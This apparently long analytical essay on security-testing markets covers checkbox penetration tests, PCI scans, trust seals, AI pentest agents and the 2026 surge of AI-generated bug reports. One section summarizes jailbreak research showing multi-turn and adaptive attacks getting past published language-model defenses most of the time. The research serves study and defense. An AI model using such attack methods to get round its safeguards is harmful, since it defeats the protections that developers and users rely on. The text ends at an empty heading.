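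A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. It is unclear how voluntary the framework is. In the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A government that can delay a release has more leverage than any card brand, but developers can't plan for requirements they haven't seen. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

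The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, is unlikely to create much demand for outside testing. It has no deadlines, and its phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when such testing is worthwhile. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories, but not Google or Meta.

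### Where demand for AI product tests comes from

All of these laws and government schemes concern a handful of frontier developers, not the online shop with a customer-service assistant. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will require testing, but the EU has postponed them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most of these systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. An ordinary shopping assistant probably won't count as high-risk even then, but since August 2026 the shop has had to tell customers that they are talking to an AI.

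Sellers nevertheless use regulation in their marketing. In *AI red teaming for safety & security*, Bugcrowd tells companies adopting AI that its service helps meet red-teaming requirements in regulations such as the EU AI Act. This is true for some clients, but the Act's explicit requirement for adversarial testing applies to developers of the most capable models. A company that only builds on one of those models may be buying the service long before any law requires it.

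Private standards are more likely to create demand for tests of AI products, as SOC 2 did for software. ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI, resembles SOC 2 in that an auditor examines the company's procedures and the company chooses its own tests. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is closer to PCI DSS because it calls for outside specialists to test an agent at least every three months for failures such as jailbreaks and harmful answers. Nothing yet forces large customers to demand the AIUC-1 certificate, but if they start to, each certified supplier will need at least four rounds of testing a year.

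The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created AIUC-1, also sells insurance for AI agents. This could give it a financial reason to want tests that predict losses, as the card brands have and the AICPA doesn't. Brundage and colleagues want insurance to create demand for audits of frontier developers. They urge governments to settle which AI risks ordinary policies cover, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. They also want governments to write audit requirements into their own purchasing rules. That could work quickly, because an agency can refuse to buy without waiting for a new law. Two of the paper's contributors work for the underwriting company, so the proposals aren't disinterested.

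### For and against mandates

The best argument for a mandate is that the company deciding whether to test doesn't bear all the harm from a failure. When a shop loses card numbers, banks have to replace the cards and often cover the fraud. A shop that considers only its own losses will buy too little testing, and many shops would buy none. The card industry asked little of the small online shops until attackers had found them, which fits this argument but doesn't show that earlier scans would have stopped the breaches. The argument is stronger for frontier AI, because the victims of a biological attack would mostly be people with no connection to the developer.

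A mandate also helps employees who already wanted a test. A security manager who can't persuade the finance department by warning about hackers can point to a deadline and a stalled contract.

But a mandate also brings in buyers who want a test only to meet the requirement. Moss Adams lists one common cause of audit delays as tests too narrow to meaningfully examine attacks from outside. Those companies had paid for a test and learned little from it. Their auditors noticed, but less careful ones might not have. A compulsory test can also use up money that a small company would have been better off spending on fixing flaws it already knew about.

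A yearly testing cycle suits AI poorly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer adjusts the model and the software around it. They want findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. PCI DSS similarly requires a new test after significant changes, but a retailer rebuilds its network far less often than a developer updates a model. If every update required a full outside test, developers would either slow down considerably or, more likely, argue that most updates weren't significant.

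On balance, the case for mandatory testing is good where outsiders bear most of the harm, as they do with frontier models. It is much weaker for a shopping assistant that might refund the wrong order, since the shop loses the money. But a rule that sets only a test date will mostly produce reports, so the requirements on testers and findings matter more than how often tests happen.

There also have to be enough testers. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth without a loss of quality among the main difficulties for frontier auditing. A law can create demand for testing immediately, but training someone to evaluate biological risks takes years. The EU's exception for developers that can't find evaluators is a reasonable response to the shortage. However, it could allow a developer whose pay, timetable or secrecy terms deter evaluators to release a model with no outside test, unless the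 AI Office is willing to judge whether the developer made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator.

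## Why many tests became checkbox exercises

A rule that requires companies to buy a test can't easily make them want a good one. Some buyers want a thorough test but can't tell which sellers provide it. Others only want a document to show an auditor or a customer, and a thorough test would just make that document cost more. Both groups tend to end up with a cheap test and a thin report, but a remedy that works for the first may do nothing for the second.

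### Buyers who can't see quality

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones, a process economists call adverse selection. The seller knows whether a car is bad and the buyer doesn't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price. Once they withdraw, the average car is worse, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

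Schneier's *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007) applied the argument to computer security. One of its examples was Secustick, a USB stick approved by French intelligence that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Reviewers at Tweakers.net found that it erased nothing, didn't encrypt the data, and had a password they could easily bypass. Schneier, an encryption expert, admitted that he couldn't tell whether a rival stick was any better. He also recalled that more than a hundred firewalls had once competed for buyers, and that the winners were easy to install and use but weren't the most secure.

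A penetration test is even harder to judge than a memory stick. Reviewers can buy a stick, break it and publish the result, but a test report is confidential and every client's system is different.

Some invented figures show how the market fails. Suppose a good test costs $30,000 to supply and is worth $50,000 to the client, while a poor test costs $5,000 and is worth $8,000. Buyers can't tell the two apart, but they know that 40% of sellers are good. The most they will sensibly pay is the average value:

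0.4 × $50,000 + 0.6 × $8,000 = $24,800

A good seller would lose $5,200 on every test at that price, so good sellers leave or start selling poor tests. Buyers then realize that only poor tests remain and won't pay more than $8,000. If 100 sellers would each have made one sale, 40 good tests disappear. Each would have created $20,000 of value beyond its cost, so the total loss is $800,000. Clients would have willingly paid for those tests if they could have recognized them.

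Good sellers stay only if the price reaches $30,000. If q is the share of sellers who are good, buyers offer 50,000q + 8,000(1 − q), which simplifies to 8,000 + 42,000q. That equals 30,000 when q is 22,000/42,000, or about 52%. If the share is lower, all the good sellers leave.

Even a market above the threshold may not stay there. When 60% of sellers are good, the price is $33,200, so a good seller makes $3,200 on each test and a poor one makes $28,200. That gives newcomers a strong incentive to sell poor tests, and enough of them would push the share of good sellers below 52%.

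The example assumes that buyers never learn anything about a seller. In a comment on Schneier's essay, John Neystadt objected that a used-car seller deals with each buyer once, whereas a software company has a reputation to protect because it needs customers to come back. Testing firms also want repeat business, but break-ins are an unreliable measure of their work. A client may go years without one after a poor test, or suffer one after a good test because it never fixed what the tester found. For the same reason, a tester can hardly offer a warranty against break-ins, one of the signals of quality Schneier suggests.

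Without good signals, buyers use whatever they can count. Schneier noticed that firewall reviews often compared speed because it was easy to measure. Scambray (2022) writes in *Pen Testing* that the usual measure in penetration testing is days of work. Days are better than nothing, but a client can't easily tell a skilled tester's ten days from a beginner's.

Another objection is that the sellers don't know much either. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that security is a market for "silver bullets", in which both sides are ignorant. It cites research that Microsoft and the security company RSA commissioned, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. The objection is about half right for penetration tests. The seller knows how long the tester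 worked and whether a person or a scanner did most of the testing, but not what the tester missed. Even a good seller may therefore be unable to prove its quality.

### Buyers who want only the certificate

Suppose a software supplier stands to gain $40,000 from a contract, but the customer won't sign without a recent test report. The supplier doesn't care what the test finds, and the customer's purchasing department accepts any report from an outside firm. The supplier would keep $35,000 after paying for a poor test, but only $10,000 after paying for a good one.

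Requiring every testing firm to display an accurate quality rating would solve Akerlof's problem. Buyers who wanted a good test could find one and would pay up to $50,000 for it, so good sellers would return. But the supplier would still choose the poor test, and might even use the ratings to find the most lenient firm.

Many buyers are somewhere in between. A buyer who can see quality will choose the good test only when its extra value exceeds its extra cost, which is $25,000 in this example. The extra value is $42,000 for a client that fixes everything the test finds. A client that expects to fix only half might put the extra value at $21,000, and would then sensibly buy the poor test. So a company with too few engineers to fix its flaws can end up buying the same test as a company that doesn't care about them.

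When a client only wants a certificate, information about the test's quality helps only if it reaches whoever accepts the certificate and that person acts on it. If the customer sometimes spots a poor test and cancels the contract, a poor test still gains the supplier more on average until the customer rejects 62.5% of them, when the average gain falls to $10,000. An auditor who reads the report but repeats none of the tests is unlikely to catch that many. Having someone other than the client choose and pay the tester may be more effective.

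### A fake shop with 35 flaws

People can rarely check a tester's work against the right answers. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) did so in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* by building an online shop with 35 known flaws and ordering the external scans that the card industry requires. A scanner could in principle find 29 of the flaws from outside, and a real shop would have had to fix 26 of those to pass. They tried six scanning services, four of which were on the PCI Security Standards Council's approved list. After each scan, they fixed only what the scanning service required, then ordered another scan, until they got a certificate.

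The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws, four found 16 or 17, and the worst, which wasn't on the approved list, found seven. All six eventually certified the shop while it still had serious flaws, and the worst scanner required only three fixes.

Some of this was poor detection. None of the six scanners detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption. But all six detected that its database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, and only two required a fix. Poor detection doesn't explain why the other four passed the shop without one. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a strict scanning company may lose customers frustrated at failing, so leniency can be profitable. But they couldn't see why each company had set its pass mark where it did.

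Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive service charged $2,995 a year and found 17 flaws. Another charged $495, used the first company's scanning system and found the same 17. A $250 service found 16. The best scanner cost $2,190, so paying more could get a better scan, but buyers couldn't tell from the price when it would.

The council told the researchers that it routinely warns scanning companies or removes them from its list based on customer feedback. That feedback should help catch scanners that produce false alarms, but it is less likely to catch lenient ones, because a shop that passed too easily has little reason to complain.

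Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 real shops that took card payments and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because they assumed that the shops had passed their scans and couldn't confirm it. One flaw also accounts for much of the total, as 760 shops loaded scripts from other websites without checking whether anyone had altered them. Still, 169 shops sent sensitive information without encryption, the same flaw that all six scanners had missed.

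The banks that receive the scan reports could in theory catch lenient scanners, but Rahaman and colleagues doubt that anyone properly reads millions of reports and questionnaires every quarter. Scanners also can't check most of the questionnaire answers. In the longest questionnaire for merchants, a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions.

### Websites that bought trust

Lenient certificates may also attract the companies that least deserve them. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on TRUSTe, which sold websites a privacy seal for their registration and checkout pages. Seals cost up to $7,999 a year, and TRUSTe had revoked only two in ten years.

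Edelman used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, signed up with new email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads to check for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of those without one.

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

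TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, since a company can turn away some applicants and still attract many untrustworthy sites. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe's rules didn't cover, such as how much email a site sent. Edelman acknowledged this, and also disclosed serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study therefore shows that the seal misled visitors who took it as a sign of general good conduct, but not that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

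Edelman's study also follows certificates over time, which is unusual. In January 1998, TRUSTe had 28 certified sites, none of them untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554, and 3.4% were untrustworthy. Edelman applied recent ratings to old membership lists, so the rise reflects changes in who held the seal and can't show whether individual sites got worse. Respectable early members probably gave the seal a good reputation, and less respectable sites could then buy the seal to benefit from it.

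A rival privacy seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, required more thorough checks. Only three of its 287 sites in the data were untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show that its members were better than average, but the pattern clearly differed from TRUSTe's. The checks were slow and applicants faced a backlog. BBBOnLine issued only 631 certificates before closing the program to new applicants, while far more websites chose TRUSTe's easier seal.

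### How a penetration test gets thinner

Scans and website seals are much simpler than penetration tests. The best evidence on penetration tests comes from Britain. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) drew on interviews with 54 people, of whom 32 worked for testing firms, 15 were clients, and the rest came from bodies that coordinate the industry. The British Standards Institution, a partner in the research, publishes standards, so it had some interest in a finding that the market needed more of them.

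Clients and testing firms blamed each other, and each described one of the two causes. Clients often couldn't tell firms apart, even when the firms had official accreditation. One client said "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert". Testing firms said that clients chose mainly on price, and one said that clients want "a tick in the box and resent any issues found".

A test can lose its value if the client leaves the weakest systems out of scope. British public bodies had to pass a test under the government's CHECK scheme to join a shared network, and bad results could bring penalties. Several clients said that other organizations deliberately narrowed the scope for this reason, and two testing firms had heard the same. Nobody admitted to doing it, so this is hearsay, but the possible penalties did give organizations a reason to do it. One client who wanted a broad test risked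 looking worse than organizations that had tested less.

Clients also bought too few days. One tester said that even experienced staff couldn't meet a published standard for testing web applications in the time clients would pay for. Some firms no longer exploited flaws by default, partly because many clients disliked it and partly because there wasn't time to check that the attack code was safe. Instead, they wrote up what an attacker could probably do. Some testers regretted this, since the test no longer involved any penetration. Others saw it as progress from the days when testers launched attack code without knowing everything it did.

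In the worst cases, a firm runs a scanner and sells the result as a penetration test. Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards report highlight* describes testing firms' frustration with competitors whose vulnerability assessments were "badged as penetration tests". One client said reports were often "basically a Nessus output in PDF format" (Nessus is a popular scanner). Clients may not notice, because a scanner's list of flaws can be long and look impressive.

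Even an accurate report can change very little. Many clients found the summaries too technical for managers and had to rewrite them. Of the 32 people from testing firms, only seven said their reports analyzed the root causes of flaws at all, and only nine said they included a command or script for checking a fix. One tester called leaving such details out a "business decision", because a client who can't check the fix has to pay for a retest.

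Testers complained that clients fixed individual flaws but ignored the causes, so the same problems came back in the next yearly test. A client with the same findings two years in a row got little benefit from the first test, whether or not anyone read the report. The interviews can't show how many clients never read their reports.

Larger clients, who usually had more technical staff, noticed the most variation in report quality, while small clients were the most satisfied. This would follow from Akerlof's model if small clients were less able to recognize poor work. Small clients may also have been easier to please, or received more attention from small testing firms that liked to meet their clients in person.

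The market hadn't collapsed as completely as the simple model predicts. Some clients were "very impressed" with their reports. Some good testers stay in business because large companies with expert staff can recognize good work and people recommend testers to each other. Scambray, an executive at the testing firm NCC Group, wrote in 2022 that quality "still varies greatly". That claim helps NCC Group present itself as one of the good firms, but it matches what the clients said.

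### Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that helped companies obtain security certificates, of faking the process. The writer, who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, alleged that Delve supplied invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance for audit firms to approve (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

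Delve disputes the claims and says its reports look alike because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates would explain identical wording but not invented meetings. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* says the allegations drew on a leak of 494 SOC 2 reports and that Delve has since left Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed it. Captain Compliance sells compliance services, so it may benefit from Delve's troubles.

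The alleged sales talks show how little a penetration test can count for in such a deal. Delve first offered a SOC 2 certificate for $15,000. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added a second security certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if everything else in the package had been free, the testing would have cost only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the customer received only a vulnerability scan in place of the test, although the public page Delve generated for the customer listed a penetration test.

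DeepDelver blames Delve for deceiving its customers, but the account also describes a buyer that realized the ready-made security policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because nobody had time to rewrite them. If the account is true, better information about Delve would have protected the customers who trusted the certificates, but it would not necessarily have changed the behavior of those who just wanted to be finished.

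IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves be legally liable.

### What basic tests still catch

Defenders of cheap testing can reply that most attackers aren't brilliant and that a routine scan finds the mistakes those attackers look for. Scambray argues that regular scanning is a minimum for any large network, since there aren't enough skilled people to test everything by hand. A fixed list of pass-or-fail checks is also a respectable product, as long as the buyer knows what they are getting.

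Data from Rahaman and colleagues offer some support. For each flaw, the table shows how many of the six scanners required the fake shop to fix it and how often it appeared in real shops.

| Flaw | Scanners that required a fix | Share of 1,203 real shops with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors can browse the server's folders | 6 | 0% |
| Debugging feature left switched on | 6 | 4% |
| Security certificate that the shop issued to itself | 5 | 1% |
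| Outdated remote-login software | 4 | 9% |
| Database open to the internet | 2 | 5% |
| Server reveals details of its software | 1 | 21% |
| No check on scripts from other websites | 1 | 63% |
| Sensitive information sent without encryption | 0 | 14% |

Flaws that nearly every scanner required shops to fix were rare in real shops, and most of the flaws that scanners ignored were more common. This pattern is consistent with shops fixing what they must to get the certificate and little else. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows which scanners the real shops used, and some flaws may be rare because web servers now avoid them by default. If so few shops go beyond what the certificate requires, a lenient scan still does some good, but a stricter passing standard would do more.

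Basic testing does harm when people treat it as proof of more than it covers. A shop that would have hired a tester may buy only a scan instead. The scan is still a clear improvement for a shop that would otherwise have done no testing.

None of these studies measured the average quality of penetration tests over time. Edelman documented a decline, but in website seals. The other studies are snapshots that show uneven and sometimes very poor work. Some of the testers whom Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought the trade had become more professional, and most interviewees praised what British accreditation had done for it. Still, many more companies have to buy tests now than in the L0pht's day, whether they want them or not, so there is good reason to expect the average test to be worse.

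### Shallow tests of AI systems

The evidence that weak AI tests give false reassurance is stronger than the evidence that companies commonly sell them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research papers and well-known industry exercises and found little agreement on the purpose of red-teaming, what testers should attack and with what resources, or what should happen to the results. It describes red-teaming as potentially valuable, but argues that presenting it as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that look protective without protecting much.

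This vagueness makes it easy to sell a poor test. A company that orders "red-teaming" for its shopping assistant might get three weeks of work by specialists or an afternoon of software running through a stored list of prompts.

If the assistant resists all 500 prompts on a stored list, its true failure rate is probably below 0.6%, but only for prompts like the ones on the list. A real attacker changes approach based on how the assistant responds. The developer may also have trained the model on similar prompts, which would make the score an even weaker predictor of how it handles new ones.

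The method of attack can greatly change a test's results. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people attack protected models over several turns of conversation. These attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses with reported success rates in the single digits for automated, single-message attacks. Several of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells human red-teaming, but later work found similar results. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of those defenses, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

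These comparisons cover defenses that researchers had tested themselves, so they don't show what commercial testers deliver. The attackers were also experts with more time and computing power than most clients would pay for. Fixed lists are still useful, much like vulnerability scans. They are cheap, allow a fair comparison between two versions of a model, and show whether an old failure has come back. But they can't support a claim that a model is safe against someone who is trying to break it.

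A decline in commercial AI testing is therefore still a prediction. Both causes should apply fairly strongly to companies that build products on AI models. Few of them can judge a tester's work, and those that need a certificate to satisfy a large customer will have the same reason as SOC 2 customers to buy the cheapest acceptable test.

Frontier developers employ people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, so they are less likely to buy a bad one by accident. The greater worry is that a developer will know which testers are thorough and choose others. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to keep developers from shopping for favorable auditors, as a precaution against what may happen as auditing grows. A developer also has more to lose than a small company does if a dangerous model passes testing, so it should want some honest tests, though not necessarily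 ones whose results outsiders can read.

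## What automation does to the business of testing

A penetration test is expensive mainly because skilled people spend days on it, so sellers have been automating parts of the work for thirty years. Automation makes searching for flaws cheaper, but it also makes it easier to send companies reports that their staff have to read.

### Scanners

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses. An administrator could run it from a web browser and get a list of problems with explanations. The press was alarmed because anyone could use SATAN to scan somebody else's network, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics over the program. The wave of break-ins that critics had predicted didn't come. A competent attacker could already make the same checks by hand.

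Scanning soon became a business. Nessus began as a free scanner in 1998, and its makers turned it into a closed commercial product in 2005. When Rahaman and colleagues later bought scans for their fake shop, a year of service cost as little as $250.

Cheap scans didn't put penetration testers out of work. Scanners are poor at detecting when a default password and a badly configured firewall together give an attacker access to the tills, as they did at Green Clothing. The card industry also still requires both scans and penetration tests.

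### AI agents

An AI agent can do much more of a tester's job. It reads a web page, guesses at a flaw, writes an attack, looks at the result and tries something else. In 2025 an agent from the startup XBOW became the first software to top HackerOne's US leaderboard, after reporting 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. The ranking is better evidence than a seller's own benchmark, since it depends on what clients accept. But it rewards quantity, and software can test for many clients at once, so the ranking doesn't show that XBOW finds flaws the best people miss.

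Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who leads XBOW, attributes its success to checking findings with ordinary code. He warns against trusting language models "when they tell you there's a vulnerability." For example, an agent may report that it can make a shop's web page run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser, a flaw called cross-site scripting. A simple program can open the page and see whether the code runs, regardless of the agent's explanation. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google's PageBreak agent has found more than 500 flaws of this type in Google's own web applications. It is harder to check automatically whether a junior employee should be able to open the payroll page, because the code may not record what the owner intended.

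The most useful comparison with people is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), in which ten professionals and several agents attacked the same university network of about 8,000 machines. One agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and finished ahead of nine of the ten people. One version of it cost $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional. But 18% of its reports were invalid, it raised more false alarms than the people did, and it struggled with graphical interfaces. The study covered only one network, and the researchers built ARTEMIS themselves.

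CyberGym is a benchmark built from known flaws in real software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of these flaws that models can find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In the benchmark's main task, the agent gets a description of the flaw and has to trigger it, which is easier than finding a flaw with no hints.

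People still have to get the owner's permission, decide what the agents may attack, and judge whether a strange result matters to the business. They also have to deal with everything the agents report.

### The report flood of 2026

Finding and describing a flaw used to take hours, and bounty programs relied on that to limit how many reports they received. Now someone with no knowledge of security can ask a chatbot to find flaws in a company's software and send in whatever it produces. The company's analyst still has to set up the software and try the attack to check the report. Elastic, a software company, used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year through HackerOne. Its analysts were already spending most of their time on reports they would close without action before the number of AI-generated reports jumped in the first half of 2026.

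The first well-known bounty program to shut down was the one for curl, a free data-transfer tool used in a huge number of products. It had paid bounties since April 2019. The share of its reports that were valid fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). At 15%, the team reads about seven reports for each real flaw, and at 5% it reads 20.

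Curl stopped paying for bug reports on January 31, 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) calls this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting." At the same time, the project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, decided this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards (*curl security moves again* (2026)). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, isn't against AI as such. He knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to an account quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

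In May, GitHub began to require a working demonstration of each flaw, one of many new rules listed in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). In July, it split its bounty into a public program and a private one, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

Apple capped bug report submissions in June. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* reports that Apple told the Financial Times it had introduced a limit and a 30-day "cool-off period". Researchers with too many open reports must wait or ask for a larger quota. The limit soon blocked some researchers Apple would have wanted to hear from. Bynario, a security team of seven, reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, but the quota stopped it from submitting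 five of them. One of the team's findings, a way to gain greater control of a Mac, could have sold for up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted Bynario.

Google warned in March that AI-generated reports were flooding its bounty for open-source software. Some described invented ways to trigger a flaw, and others described real mistakes in code that an attacker could never reach. Google asked for stronger proof and dropped some rewards, but on October 1 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself. It still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and deliver the software. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027 (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

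Junk reports are probably only part of the explanation. A company that can run a strong model over its own code has less reason to pay outsiders to do the same. Google's internal agents reportedly prevent hundreds of vulnerabilities every month, so an outsider with an ordinary AI subscription is increasingly likely to report a flaw Google already knows about.

### Valid reports that nobody has time to fix

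HackerOne has mostly kept up with the growing number of reports. The platform received 130% more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and by October its staff and software were processing about 2.4 times as many as the year before, according to *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026). AI agents now handle close to half of the volume by closing clear spam, duplicates and other easy cases. If the researcher comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews it. These are HackerOne's own figures, and its claim that the agents are as accurate as its analysts covers only the easier decisions. Lee also oversimplifies the history by calling January 2026 the "human-only submission era", since curl's team had been complaining about AI reports since 2024, when it was using HackerOne.

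Fixes have not kept up with discoveries. Companies resolve critical flaws 61% faster than two years ago, but their backlog of valid, unresolved findings has grown by 131%, according to HackerOne (2026). Better filters for junk reports won't shrink this backlog, because the findings in it are valid.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, shows the problem on a larger scale. It gives selected organizations access to Anthropic's strongest models to look for flaws, and Anthropic also scans open-source software itself. By November 2, Anthropic had collected 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the projects' maintainers and knew of patches for 629.

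The security company VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity went through Anthropic's public ledger, which has a line for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the full count:

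| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so it is unfair of Garrity to compare the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates and call the result "a staggering failure". Of the flaws reported, about 4% have been fixed by the ledger's count and 12% by Anthropic's own total. Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches, which may explain some of the difference. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, so their fixes don't appear at all.

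Even by Anthropic's numbers, though, the gap between flaws reported and flaws patched is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. Over the next five months it reported about 6.6 flaws for every new patch, and the number reported but not known to be fixed rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

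Not all of those are real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without review by an outside firm, some at the maintainers' request. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service that sends such unreviewed reports to any eligible project that signs up. Curl received 45 reports from Anthropic, and Stenberg had assessed 25 by early November, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity. That is far below the 94.2% success rate, but the reviewing firms count a bug as valid even if the maintainer sees no need to fix it. Curl's code has also had far more scrutiny than most, so there may be less left to find.

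Duplicates are increasing too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found two in September and more than 1,600 in November. Some of that increase must be late bookkeeping, but many people are now running similar models over the same public code, and Lee reports the same pattern in HackerOne's open-source programs. If several researchers find a flaw in the same month, attackers can find it too, so leaving it unfixed becomes more dangerous.

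Attackers seem to have made little use of these flaws so far. VulnCheck has linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two. Garrity takes this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about the danger. It could also mean that maintainers fixed the worst ones in time.

### Do barriers to reporting help?

Caps, deposits and demands for a working demonstration make flaws harder to report. Oyama and colleagues modeled mathematically how this affects the company receiving the reports. In their model, skilled researchers and attackers race to find the same severe flaws, and researchers join the bounty program until the expected reward no longer justifies the effort. The barriers don't affect attackers, who don't submit reports.

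In the main example, which has ten attackers, stricter rules cut the pool of experts from 25.8 to 8.8. Each remaining expert has fewer rivals and searches harder, but all of them together search less than before, so attackers reach more flaws first. The company suffers more from breaches, while it saves money on bounties and triage. Which effect is larger depends on the triage burden, β, which is how much processing work each unit of searching creates for the company. The results fit a straight line:

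change in the company's cost = 1.177 − 5.575β

The 1.177 is the extra damage minus the saving on bounties, and the other term is the saving on triage. They cancel out when β is about 0.211.

| Triage burden (β) | Cost before the stricter rules | Cost after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

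So barriers to reporting hurt companies that can triage reports cheaply and help those that find triage expensive. The threshold between the two rises with the cost of a breach, from 0.118 when a breach costs 10 units to 0.849 when it costs 100. A bank should therefore be more reluctant than a game studio to make reporting harder.

A company can't tell whether it is above or below 0.211, because the units exist only inside the model. Oyama and colleagues took the inputs from an earlier model's worked examples, not from real programs. When they changed the attackers' gains so that attackers would find a bug first at a more realistic rate, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. The main result also assumes that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts its bounty never gains from the barriers, because it can reduce the number of reports by paying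 less.

The model's most important omission is junk reports. It assumes that every report comes from an expert genuinely looking for severe flaws, so it leaves out the benefit of blocking spam, which is why platforms introduced the barriers. The model is therefore not an argument against what curl or Google did, but it does give platforms a good reason to check whom a barrier keeps out. The delay to Bynario's reports is the kind of harm it describes. A platform could easily miss that harm. In the main example, each remaining expert's chance of finding a given flaw first rises from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the average researcher looks more successful while the software gets less protection.

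### Automated red-teaming of AI systems

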